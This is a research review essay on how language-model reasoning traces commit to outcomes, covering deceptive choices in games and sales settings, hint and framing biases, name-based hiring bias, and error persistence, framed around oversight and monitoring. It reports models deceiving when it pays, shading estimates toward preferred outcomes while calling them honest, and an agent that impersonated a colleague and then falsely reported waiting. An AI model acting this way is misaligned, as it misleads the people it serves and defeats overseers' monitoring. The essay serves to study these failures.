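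### When a trace turns deceptive

An overseer may care less about a wrong answer than about a harmful choice. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five settings in which deception pays but no instruction asks for it:

- a card game in which a player announces the rank of face-down cards and can lie about it;
- a maze in which a guide, paid per instruction, can recommend a detour;
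- an investment adviser who earns most from the product that is worst for the client;
- a used-car seller who can conceal a known defect;
- a job candidate who can invent a better competing offer.

The rules of each setting determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's intent. The label is loosest in the maze, where any move off the shortest path counts as deception. Merrill and Srivastava admit that this could include bad navigation, but the guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, so honest mistakes should be fewer than in an ordinary maze.

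From each starting situation, they kept one honest and one deceptive trace. They then estimated V_k, here the probability of a deceptive outcome, from 50 continuations per prefix. To limit the compute, they searched each trace for the sharpest change in V_k, testing 14 or 15 prefixes on average. Even this took about 24 GPUs running for six weeks.

They call a sentence a deceptive juncture if it raises the probability of deception by more than 0.3, and an honest juncture if it lowers that probability by more than 0.3. A change of that size is about three standard errors, so few junctures are likely to be noise.

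| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Mean position of the first | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Mean position of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Deceptive junctures come fairly late, on average 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the trace. But that average covers only the traces that have a juncture, and in three of the four models most deceptive traces do not have one.

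### Deceptive traces without a juncture

Some of these traces were probably close to decided from the start. If a situation leads to deception 80 per cent of the time, V_0 is 0.8, and the probability of deception rises by only 0.2 overall in a deceptive trace. Such a trace cannot contain a rise of more than 0.3 unless the probability falls first. In an honest trace from the same situation, the probability has to fall by 0.8, which is more than enough for an honest juncture. A high starting rate should therefore produce few deceptive junctures and many honest ones, and a low starting rate the reverse.

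The table fits this well, because the models with fewer deceptive junctures have more honest ones. The contrast is sharper within single settings. In the job negotiation, Llama-8B had a deceptive juncture in 4.1 per cent of deceptive traces and an honest one in 71.0 per cent of honest traces. For Qwen-7B in the maze, the figures were 81.8 and 1.6 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B's low figure of 16 per cent may therefore mean that, in many of the selected situations, it was inclined to deceive before it wrote anything. However, those situations are not a fair sample of its behaviour, because each had to produce both outcomes.

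Starting rates cannot explain every missing juncture. In the card game, Qwen-14B had junctures in only 26.1 per cent of deceptive traces and 10.9 per cent of honest ones. Whatever V_0 was, either the deceptive or the honest trace in each situation had to move by at least 0.5. Yet in at least 63 per cent of situations, neither had a juncture. Most of these traces must have reached their outcome in smaller steps, or the model made the choice only when it wrote its final action, after the last sentence tested. Smaller steps are common in Merrill and Srivastava's figures, where about two thirds of the changes larger than 0.1 were between 0.1 and 0.2.

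The limited search may also have missed some junctures, especially in traces that rose and fell more than once. Missed junctures are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the method searches for the steepest rise.

### Whether people and classifiers can see a juncture

To check that junctures are meaningful to readers, Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers short excerpts from traces that ended in deception. When the excerpt stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26.1 per cent of cases and otherwise called the outcome unclear. When the excerpt included the juncture, that figure rose to 78.7 per cent.

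In a second test, workers read the reasoning and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. In 34.2 per cent of responses, they said there was no such sentence. When the majority chose one, it matched the automatic choice 96.8 per cent of the time. Both tests used only traces with a detected juncture, so they don't measure how well readers would do on traces without one.

The wording of junctures varies between settings. Classifiers trained on the words in four settings did little better than chance in the fifth, with an AUROC of at most 0.544. Classifiers that combined the model's activations with its attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each earlier token, reached 0.70 to 0.76. Junctures therefore have something in common across settings, but an alarm with that accuracy would make many mistakes.

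Merrill and Srivastava also intervened at the juncture. Using directions derived from the card game, they steered Qwen-7B's activations towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the sentence preceding the juncture. Deception fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent, averaged over all five settings. The effect is modest, partly because the model could return to deception once the steering ended. A juncture often moves a trace much closer to an outcome, but the trace can also reach that outcome in other ways.

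### Honest stretches last longer

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. They made the model choose after every sentence of its reasoning and measured how long each run of honest or deceptive choices lasted. Honest runs were longer, even in traces that ended with the deceptive option, and they lengthened more consistently as the trace went on. Under this measure, a deceptive outcome becomes fixed later than an honest one.

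Deceptive answers were also much more likely than honest ones to flip when Yuan and colleagues resampled the reasoning, paraphrased the dilemma or added noise to the model's activations. They interpret this as a sign that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space. Part of the asymmetry would appear even without a difference in stability, because the models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time before any reasoning. If that rate held for every dilemma, resampling would flip 80 per cent of deceptive answers and 20 per cent of honest ones. The run lengths are better evidence because they come from equal numbers of traces that switched in each direction.

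A deceptive ending can also be hard to predict. Yuan and colleagues cut traces just before they revealed the decision and asked another model to predict it. It was right for about 97 per cent of honest endings and 53 per cent of deceptive ones. In a balanced sample, its predictions of deception were therefore right about 95 per cent of the time, but it missed nearly half of the deceptive endings. Many of the traces it missed read like even-handed lists of pros and cons. Merrill and Srivastava's crowd workers did better, but on traces chosen because one sentence had sharply shifted the outcome. Yuan and colleagues also measured what models recommend, which may differ from what they do when they stand to gain.

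### Why commitment can be both early and late

Part of the disagreement comes from reporting positions as percentages. Wang and Zhu find that Qwen3-32B becomes committed after 25 per cent of the trace in thinking mode and 39 per cent with thinking switched off. But its traces average 2,878 tokens in thinking mode and 698 without it, so those positions are at roughly 720 and 270 tokens. In thinking mode the model writes more before it commits, but the percentage is lower because it writes far more afterwards.

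Other differences are real, and a single model can show them on different tasks. On mathematics, logic and science problems that gpt-oss-20b cannot solve without reasoning, its forced answer tends to settle around or after the middle of the trace. In Merrill and Srivastava's settings, most of its deceptive traces have no sharp turning point. On puzzles with several correct solutions, its choice of solution is partly fixed before it starts writing.

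The puzzles come from *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026), which tested gpt-oss-20b and other models on assignment problems with two, four or six valid solutions. On problems with six, a model's most common solution made up 58 to 72 per cent of its valid answers, compared with about 26 per cent if it had chosen uniformly. The prompt strongly influenced which solution was most common. Reversing the order in which it listed the possible values shifted 42 to 49 percentage points of the answers towards the solution that a simple search in the new order would find first. The models could still produce the solutions they rarely chose, and did so 95 to 100 per cent of the time on average when extra clues ruled out every other solution. A model can therefore sometimes reach a different outcome even when one is likely from the start, whereas ProRL seemed unable to do so on its locked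 problems.

The right measure for an overseer depends on the decision. A forced answer is the relevant test for whether to stop the model and use its current answer, because it simulates stopping. To decide whether to roll back, the overseer must use V_k and needs its value at both the current step and the earlier one. If the probability of deception jumped from 0.2 to 0.7 at one sentence, the point just before that sentence is a good place to return to. If the probability was already 0.8 before the first word, returning to the start gains almost nothing, and the overseer has to change the prompt or the model.

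## How hints and framings bend a whole trace

A prompt can make an outcome more likely before the model writes a word, for example by including an irrelevant number, somebody's opinion, or wording that makes one answer seem more welcome than another. The best-known effect of this kind in people is anchoring, in which a first number or suggestion shifts later judgements towards it.

### Anchoring in people and in models

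Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun it in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

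People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 for those who saw them ascending. The correct answer is 40,320. They attributed the low estimates to people multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting too little from the result.

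A common index of anchoring divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between their anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is 20/55, or about 0.36. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) applied this index to language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, using questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They also tested irrelevant numbers, such as the result of a slot machine. The two reasoning models showed clear anchoring on 22 and 25 per cent of questions, compared with 27 to 61 per cent for nine other models. They conclude that reasoning offers some protection, but they compared different models, several of them very small. GPT-4o, the least anchored of the non-reasoning models, showed clear anchoring only about two percentage points more often than DeepSeek-R1.

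In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied the amount of reasoning instead. Seven models answered 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had one version with an irrelevant feature and one without. Anchors pulled every model's answers towards them, by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale. Longer reasoning did not measurably reduce the pull.

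However, the models did not reason for long. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but at that setting Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 and GPT-5.1 only 118. With just five anchoring scenarios, the study could also have missed a moderate reduction in anchoring. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five, but by less than a tenth, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

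When Kraishan described the same choice in terms of gains or losses, the models' answers shifted by about a third of the scale in the opposite direction to people's. An overseer therefore can't assume that a framing affects a model the way it affects people.

### A preferred answer can decide when the model stops revising

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, and tested the good cause on both sides so that any anchoring on the threshold would cancel out. An unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side about half the time. Estimates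 from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell there about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-5.6.

In one trace, an estimate below 40 million would trigger the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 first assumed 450 spots per giraffe, which gave 54 million. It then tried 400, 350 and 300 spots, which gave 48, 41 and 36 million, and stopped there. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly describes the estimate as honest. Each assumption is reasonable, so a reader checking them one at a time would find little to object to. The bias came from revising the assumption until the total fell below the threshold.

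The same habit makes it hard to tell whether longer reasoning helps. In most models, longer traces were less biased, but models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate was unwelcome, so long traces include more of those cases. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, which is better evidence because Betley and colleagues chose the setting. Kraishan's result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer reasoning, since it covers other biases and mostly short traces.

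### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues tested how a hint spreads through a trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They ran each question 100 times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and 100 times without it. The hinted answer was always wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common.

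For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it after every sentence, placed each prefix under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations of each. This gives V_k for the hinted answer when the hint can influence the continuations only through the text already written.

V_k usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post by the same group, gives the example of a 30-sentence trace in which the first eight sentences raise the share of hinted answers from 10 to 30 per cent. The curves for individual traces are also gradual, so averaging did not hide sudden jumps.

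Some rise was inevitable, because Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. A comparison of token probabilities mentioned in the post is better evidence of the hint's influence. The sentences that most raised the chance of the hinted answer tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely.

The effect of a hint can be written in terms of V_k. Let p(s) be the probability that the model writes sentence s next without the hint, q(s) the probability with it, and V(s) the chance of the hinted answer if the model continues from s without the hint. The expected change in V_k from one sentence written under the hint is

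Σ_s [q(s) − p(s)] V(s)

Without the hint, q equals p and the expected change is zero, which is the martingale property. With the hint, V_k can drift upwards even though no sentence is unusual. According to the post, a hint might raise the probability of a supporting sentence from 5 to 10 per cent. If that sentence makes the hinted answer 20 points more likely than the sentences it displaces, V_k drifts up by an average of 1 point at each such opportunity, or 20 points over twenty of them.

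Hints also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted traces. The group tested whether this drop could explain the whole effect and found no evidence that it did. The hint seems to influence both which points the model raises and which it later questions.

These results describe how hints work when they change a model's answer, which they usually don't. The post cites an earlier test in which hints changed DeepSeek-R1's answers in only 4 to 15 per cent of cases, and Betley and colleagues note that recent models often ignore such hints. But their donation bets still swayed recent models, so a model that resists a professor's opinion may not resist other framings.

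### The same résumé under different names

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied; on average, 46 per cent of the answers were in favour of an interview.

For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. You can learn almost nothing about a sentence's effect from a single continuation, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the interview rate across each group. Describing the candidate as overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often did too.

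According to the post, the candidate's name changed how often the model called the candidate too senior, and how often it then pointed out the value of seniority. Either remark would be acceptable in an assessment of any candidate. Macar and colleagues then compared traces for Black women and white men, the pair with the largest difference in interview rates. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to be more common for the group that got more interviews, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.25).

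In a separate regression, the sentences in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. That share may be too high. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts rejection almost perfectly but has hardly any causal effect, because the decision is already made by then. If the regression included such sentences, they would absorb much of the name's effect without explaining it.

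### When the pull comes from the model's own first answer

A model may favour an answer even if nothing in the prompt suggests one. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this initial belief by the probabilities a model assigns to the options before it reasons. They measured its strength by entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. They then separated two ways in which the belief could matter:

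P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Here Q is the question, B the initial belief, R the reasoning and A the answer. The first factor describes which reasoning the model writes, and the second describes how it uses that reasoning to answer.

When Mistral-7B had a strong belief about a common-sense question, it wrote less, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and more often produced reasoning that supported its initial answer. In these cases, the quality of the reasoning also had less bearing on the final answer.

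Wan and colleagues tested how models use reasoning separately from how they write it. They gave one model reasoning written by another that supported a different answer from the first model's. Models followed this reasoning in 57 to 83 per cent of cases when their beliefs were weak, depending on the model and dataset, but in only 38 to 51 per cent when their beliefs were strong.

This resistance is not necessarily bias. The score counts agreement with the supplied reasoning whether or not that reasoning is right, and a model that is confident and correct should resist a bad argument. The rest of the evidence is correlational, and all three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning.

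*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), which is also relevant to newer models, reports that full reasoning often ends in the same wrong answer that the model gives without reasoning. The early answer may not have influenced the later one, because a model with a stable misconception would reach the same wrong answer with or without reasoning.

### One bad sentence or many acceptable ones

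In the cyclist example, an overseer can delete the one sentence that contains the error, but the effect of a framing isn't confined to one sentence. In the example with a drift of 1 point per sentence, deleting the latest sentence and resampling it without the hint would undo only 1 point of drift on average.

Reading the trace may not reveal the problem either. In the post's informal tests, smaller models found no fault with hinted traces. Frontier models often accepted the flawed reasoning too, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A classifier that only counted words did somewhat better, distinguishing hinted from unhinted traces with 65 to 75 per cent accuracy, partly because hinted traces contain fewer words such as "maybe" and "alternatively".

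A more reliable test is to change the suspected feature and compare many traces. An overseer could remove the professor's opinion, swap the two sides of the bet, or put another name on the résumé. If the answers shift, the feature biases the model on average, but the test can't establish whether a particular trace would have ended differently.

The post argues that such hidden influences are limited. To favour a useful sentence without writing down why, a model must identify it as useful within a single pass of computation. That may be enough to bias a judgement, but a complicated hidden plan would be much harder to carry out this way.

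### What removing the hint can repair

If an overseer discovers the hint halfway through a trace and deletes it from the prompt but keeps the text written so far, new sentences no longer lean towards the hinted answer. The martingale property then applies again, so V_k stays on average where the hint left it. For example, if the first eight sentences raised the chance of the wrong answer from 10 to 30 per cent, it remains 30 per cent on average after the hint is deleted.

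Correcting a hint but leaving it in place may do less than removing it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by between about 1.8 and 10, compared with a control in which the Thursday sentence was about a dinner. The models could still favour Monday overall, but the correction did not cancel the effect of the original statement. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that an outdated value still measurably influenced models several turns after an update, though they did not necessarily return to it.

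How well a model takes in a correction depends on the model and the task. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on conversations in which new information changes the right answer. When the task was to reason about conclusions that hold unless an exception turns up, GPT-5.1 kept its original answer 43 per cent of the time, while GPT-5-mini almost never did. When the task was to reason about properties that a category inherits from a broader one, GPT-5.1 kept its original answer only 5 per cent of the time.

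The surest repair is to remove the hint and restart, which returns the chance of the hinted answer to what it would be without the hint but discards the tokens already written. Cleaning the prompt before the model begins wastes fewer tokens. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, coding agents graded responses that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models, and they gave higher marks to responses labelled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Deleting the labels would leave no model names to bias either agent.

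Supplying missing facts may help more than a clean restart when the model itself tends toward the wrong answer, as ProRL did on its locked problems. Wan and colleagues found that, on questions requiring background knowledge, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had to recall the facts and by 7.4 points when the prompt provided them. The gain also roughly doubled for Llama3-8B but shrank slightly for OLMo2-7B.

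## Why later steps often fail to undo an early error

When a hint or a bad opening leads a model into an error, the model can still correct it later in the trace. A long trace leaves more room for checking than a short one, but whether that makes it safer depends on how often later steps repair an error and how completely.

### A simple model of errors and repairs

Suppose a model makes an error at 2 per cent of its steps, whatever came before, and never corrects one. The chance that a 50-step trace contains no error is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to show that the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of a single step. For a success rate of one half, that gives 35 steps at an accuracy of 0.98 and 69 steps at 0.99, so halving the error rate roughly doubles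 the length of task the model can complete half the time.

Suppose that at each step, an on-track trace has a 2 per cent chance of going off track, and an off-track trace has a 10 per cent chance of getting back on track. The share of traces on track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 83 per cent.

Repair might also get harder as later steps build on the error. Suppose the chance of repair is 10 per cent at the first step after the error and falls by a fifth with each further step, to 8 per cent, then 6.4 per cent. Multiplying the chances of missing the error at every step gives about 60 per cent, so the model would repair only about 40 per cent of its errors, however long the trace runs.

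| Assumption about repair | On track after 50 steps | On track after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36% | 13% |
| 10% chance at every step | 83% | 83% |
| 10% chance, falling by a fifth per step | 54% | 30% |

These rates are invented for illustration. All three versions assume that an error doesn't make further errors more likely, and the two that include repair also assume that a repaired trace is as good as one that never went wrong. Neither assumption fully holds in real traces, and the chance of repair varies greatly with the kind of error.

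Some of an agent's errors also become permanent, for example when it sends a message it can't take back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a state for permanent errors to the model. In its illustrative example, an agent goes wrong at 3 per cent of steps, and an unrepaired error has a 5 per cent chance per step of becoming permanent. When the chance of repair rises from 0 to 25 per cent per step, the share of runs that complete 100 steps without a permanent error rises from about 10 to about 60 per cent.

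### Whether one error leads to more

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays the same after an error. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100, counting only whether the latest addition was right.

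The models became less accurate as the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse as the researchers added errors. This may be because a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

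With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. But those errors were in earlier turns. The setup removed the reasoning from those turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. Within a single trace, however, a wrong line remains part of the input for every later token.

Within reasoning traces, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1 per cent after a correct step and 8.9 per cent after a faulty one. Errors probably cluster in this way partly because some traces are harder than others. If each trace had its own constant error rate, and those rates had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points around a mean of 3 per cent, the same figures would appear even if no error caused another.

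Repeated runs of the same task give a better comparison. In a study of tool-using agents that Wang and colleagues cite, a call that departed from the usual course made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too, after controlling for the model and the task. Together with the results from the rewritten histories, this is fairly good evidence against a constant error rate, at least for models that don't reason before each answer.

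Earlier wrong answers in a conversation can also make a model's usual success rate a poor predictor of how well it will do next. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared success rates on the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two rates was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two wrong answers.

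### False states that models follow

Researchers can study how an error propagates by inserting one and observing what the model does next. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task where the correct state is known at every step. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must track them through up to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a different one and let the model continue.

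Larger models followed the false arrangement more often. Qwen3-0.6B gave an answer consistent with it 18 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-14B nearly 100 per cent. Qwen3-0.6B mostly produced some other wrong arrangement and returned to the true one only 3 per cent of the time, so its low rate wasn't due to correcting the error. No model with a full breakdown of outcomes returned to the true arrangement more than 6 per cent of the time. Larger models still followed the false arrangement more often when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been right up to the edit.

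The chance of repairing this kind of error is therefore close to zero from the start. This failure is understandable, because the false arrangement is a possible one, so nothing looks wrong, and the only way to detect the error is to redo every earlier swap. The larger models also do well at the task because they rely on the last written state. Without written steps, none of the capable models did better than chance on four or more swaps.

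Xin tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. A model trained to check its work might go back and redo the swaps.

### Slips that models repair

Arithmetic slips are much easier to catch, because the numbers needed to redo the calculation are still in the trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

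Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error in 81.9 per cent of the MATH500 cases. In another 10.8 per cent, its reasoning still ended in the wrong result but its final answer was right. The combined 93 per cent is among the strongest evidence that self-correction can work. On the easier GSM8K problems, the combined figure was only 63 per cent.

Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output mostly corrected their errors without showing the correction in the trace. On GSM8K, they corrected fewer than 6 per cent of errors in the trace itself, but when the trace reached a wrong conclusion, they still gave the right answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. In one example, the reasoning ends at $20, but the model gives the correct answer, $18. An overseer reading only the trace would have predicted the wrong answer. The effect persisted on new problems that the models could not have memorized. It also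 persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models were not solving the problem again.

Models can also recover from longer distractions, especially if they have already done some sound work. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning at different points in the traces of five small models. They recovered in 44 to 89 per cent of cases when the distraction came at the very start, and in 62 to 98 per cent when it came later. Each model did worst with the distraction at the start, where it had no work of its own to return to. The experiment varied where the distraction began, so it doesn't show whether an error gets harder to repair as it ages.

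### The model's own errors

Phan and colleagues also examined ordinary traces, with no inserted slips. In these, a wrong conclusion almost always led to a wrong answer. They report a recovery rate of 1.9 per cent or less, but they calculate it over all traces, most of which had nothing to recover from. Among traces that reached a wrong conclusion, the rate is between 0 and 11 per cent, depending on the model and dataset, which is still far below the rate for inserted slips.

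The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because an error they corrected before the end of the trace would not count as a wrong conclusion. However, Phan and colleagues also observed that models rarely make such corrections in ordinary traces.

I would also expect such a gap for a simpler reason. The inserted slips were on problems the models could usually solve, while their own errors are concentrated on problems they find hard. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again when it checks, but it has no tendency to repeat a slip like 3 + 4 = 6 that is there only because a researcher inserted it. The inserted text may also be off-policy, and Macar and colleagues found that models often override such text.

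*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" to explain why two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. According to this hypothesis, stronger models no longer make the shallow errors, so the ones they still make are deeper and harder to correct. Because the comparison covers only three models, it can suggest this explanation but not establish it.

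If some errors are easier to repair than others, the average chance of repair will fall with time even if no individual error gets harder to repair. Suppose half of all errors are slips, which have a 20 per cent chance of repair at each step, and the other half are misconceptions, which are never repaired. The average chance of repair is 10 per cent just after the error. After five steps, most of the slips have been repaired, and the average for the remaining errors is down to 5 per cent. An error that has survived several steps is therefore less likely to be repaired, mainly because it is more likely to be a misconception.

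Agents can also discover errors when their tools or surroundings contradict them. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

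In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Since every run in the sample had failed, the study can't estimate how often agents recover, but it does show that the failures were seldom due to a lack of evidence. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers agent runs of 20 to 200 steps. The median step of the first mistake was 14, 7 and 2.5 in the three groups with a reported figure. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents in that dataset seldom noticed their own mistakes and often stayed off track after the first one.

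### What an abandoned attempt leaves behind

Even when a model notices an error and changes course, the failed attempt stays in its context. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a repaired trace is as good as a clean one. They had a language model turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the abandoned branches. Among traces for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were less often correct. This held for all ten models, on both mathematics and science questions.

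Feng and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random pick. They treat this as causal evidence, but they chose between finished traces without changing any steps in them. A model that can't find the answer will also keep trying and abandoning methods, so the failed branches could result from the model's difficulty with the problem rather than cause the wrong answer.

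In their second experiment, they cut incorrect traces just after an abandoned branch and sampled eight continuations with the branch kept, deleted, or replaced by a short summary.

| Model and branch | Correct with the branch kept | Correct with the branch deleted | Correct with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
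| GPT-OSS-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the abandoned branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that mistakes still influence models after they backtrack. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* similarly finds that a withdrawn statement still influences what a model writes.

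The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because every trace in the test had failed. Deleting a branch rolls the trace back to where the branch began, and in failed traces V_k tends to fall across almost any stretch of text, so some gain would appear even if abandoned branches did no harm on average. A fairer test would also delete abandoned branches from successful traces, where deletion might even hurt because the model could try the same failed approach again.

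For DeepSeek-R1, the summary worked nearly as well as deletion, so the harm seems to come more from the detailed text of the attempt than from the information that it failed. For GPT-OSS-120B's first branch, however, the summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points.

How early the first abandoned step occurred had little or no correlation with whether the answer was right. But abandoned steps include only errors that the model detected, or at least directions that it dropped. An early error that the model never drops isn't counted, so a trace can be wrong throughout without containing an abandoned step.

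*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before each failure. Some failures recurred in every continuation, while in other cases at least one continuation reached the right answer. Requiring only one success is a lenient standard, since ten tries from a prefix with V_k = 0.10 would include at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. The result also concerns avoiding the error rather than undoing it, because the new continuations start before the error occurs.

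### How often a second look changes the answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this checking in 3,427 traces from each of eight models on mathematics problems, comparing each candidate answer in a trace with the next. The checks left the answer unchanged more than 90 per cent of the time, and usually corrected a wrong answer less than 2 per cent of the time. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

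A model that keeps a wrong answer through all this checking is in lock-in. But most of the unchanged answers in a test like this are right, and checking can't improve them. A better measure of repair is the share of wrong first answers that checking corrects. Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments, in which a small detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, provides an estimate. Letting the model continue raised accuracy from 94.4 to 97.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 65.0 to 70.8 per cent on AIME 2025. On balance, further reasoning corrected about half of the wrong first answers on MATH-500 and a sixth on AIME 2025. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the detector sometimes stops the model in the wrong place.

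Reflection repairs a fair number of errors on easy problems and far fewer on hard ones. It is also poorly targeted, since the models reflected more on the easier problems. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, trace excessive reflection to a conflict between the model's reasoning and the answer it guessed when it first saw the question. If so, a model would spend a lot of checking on a correct derivation that contradicts a bad guess, and presumably little on a wrong derivation that agrees with it.

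Changing the whole approach is a more drastic kind of reflection. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces, mostly from small models, and found that the model switched strategies in 6.3 per cent of them. Their main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, was correct in 2.6 per cent of traces with a switch and 16.4 per cent of traces without one.

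That contrast exaggerates the difference, because about 83 per cent of the main model's shifts were on sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. Among attempts at the same mathematics problem, accuracy was about 8 points lower in those with a shift. On crossword clues, traces with a shift were more accurate overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among attempts at the same clue. Since models are likely to change strategy when the current one is failing, these results don't show that the change does harm.

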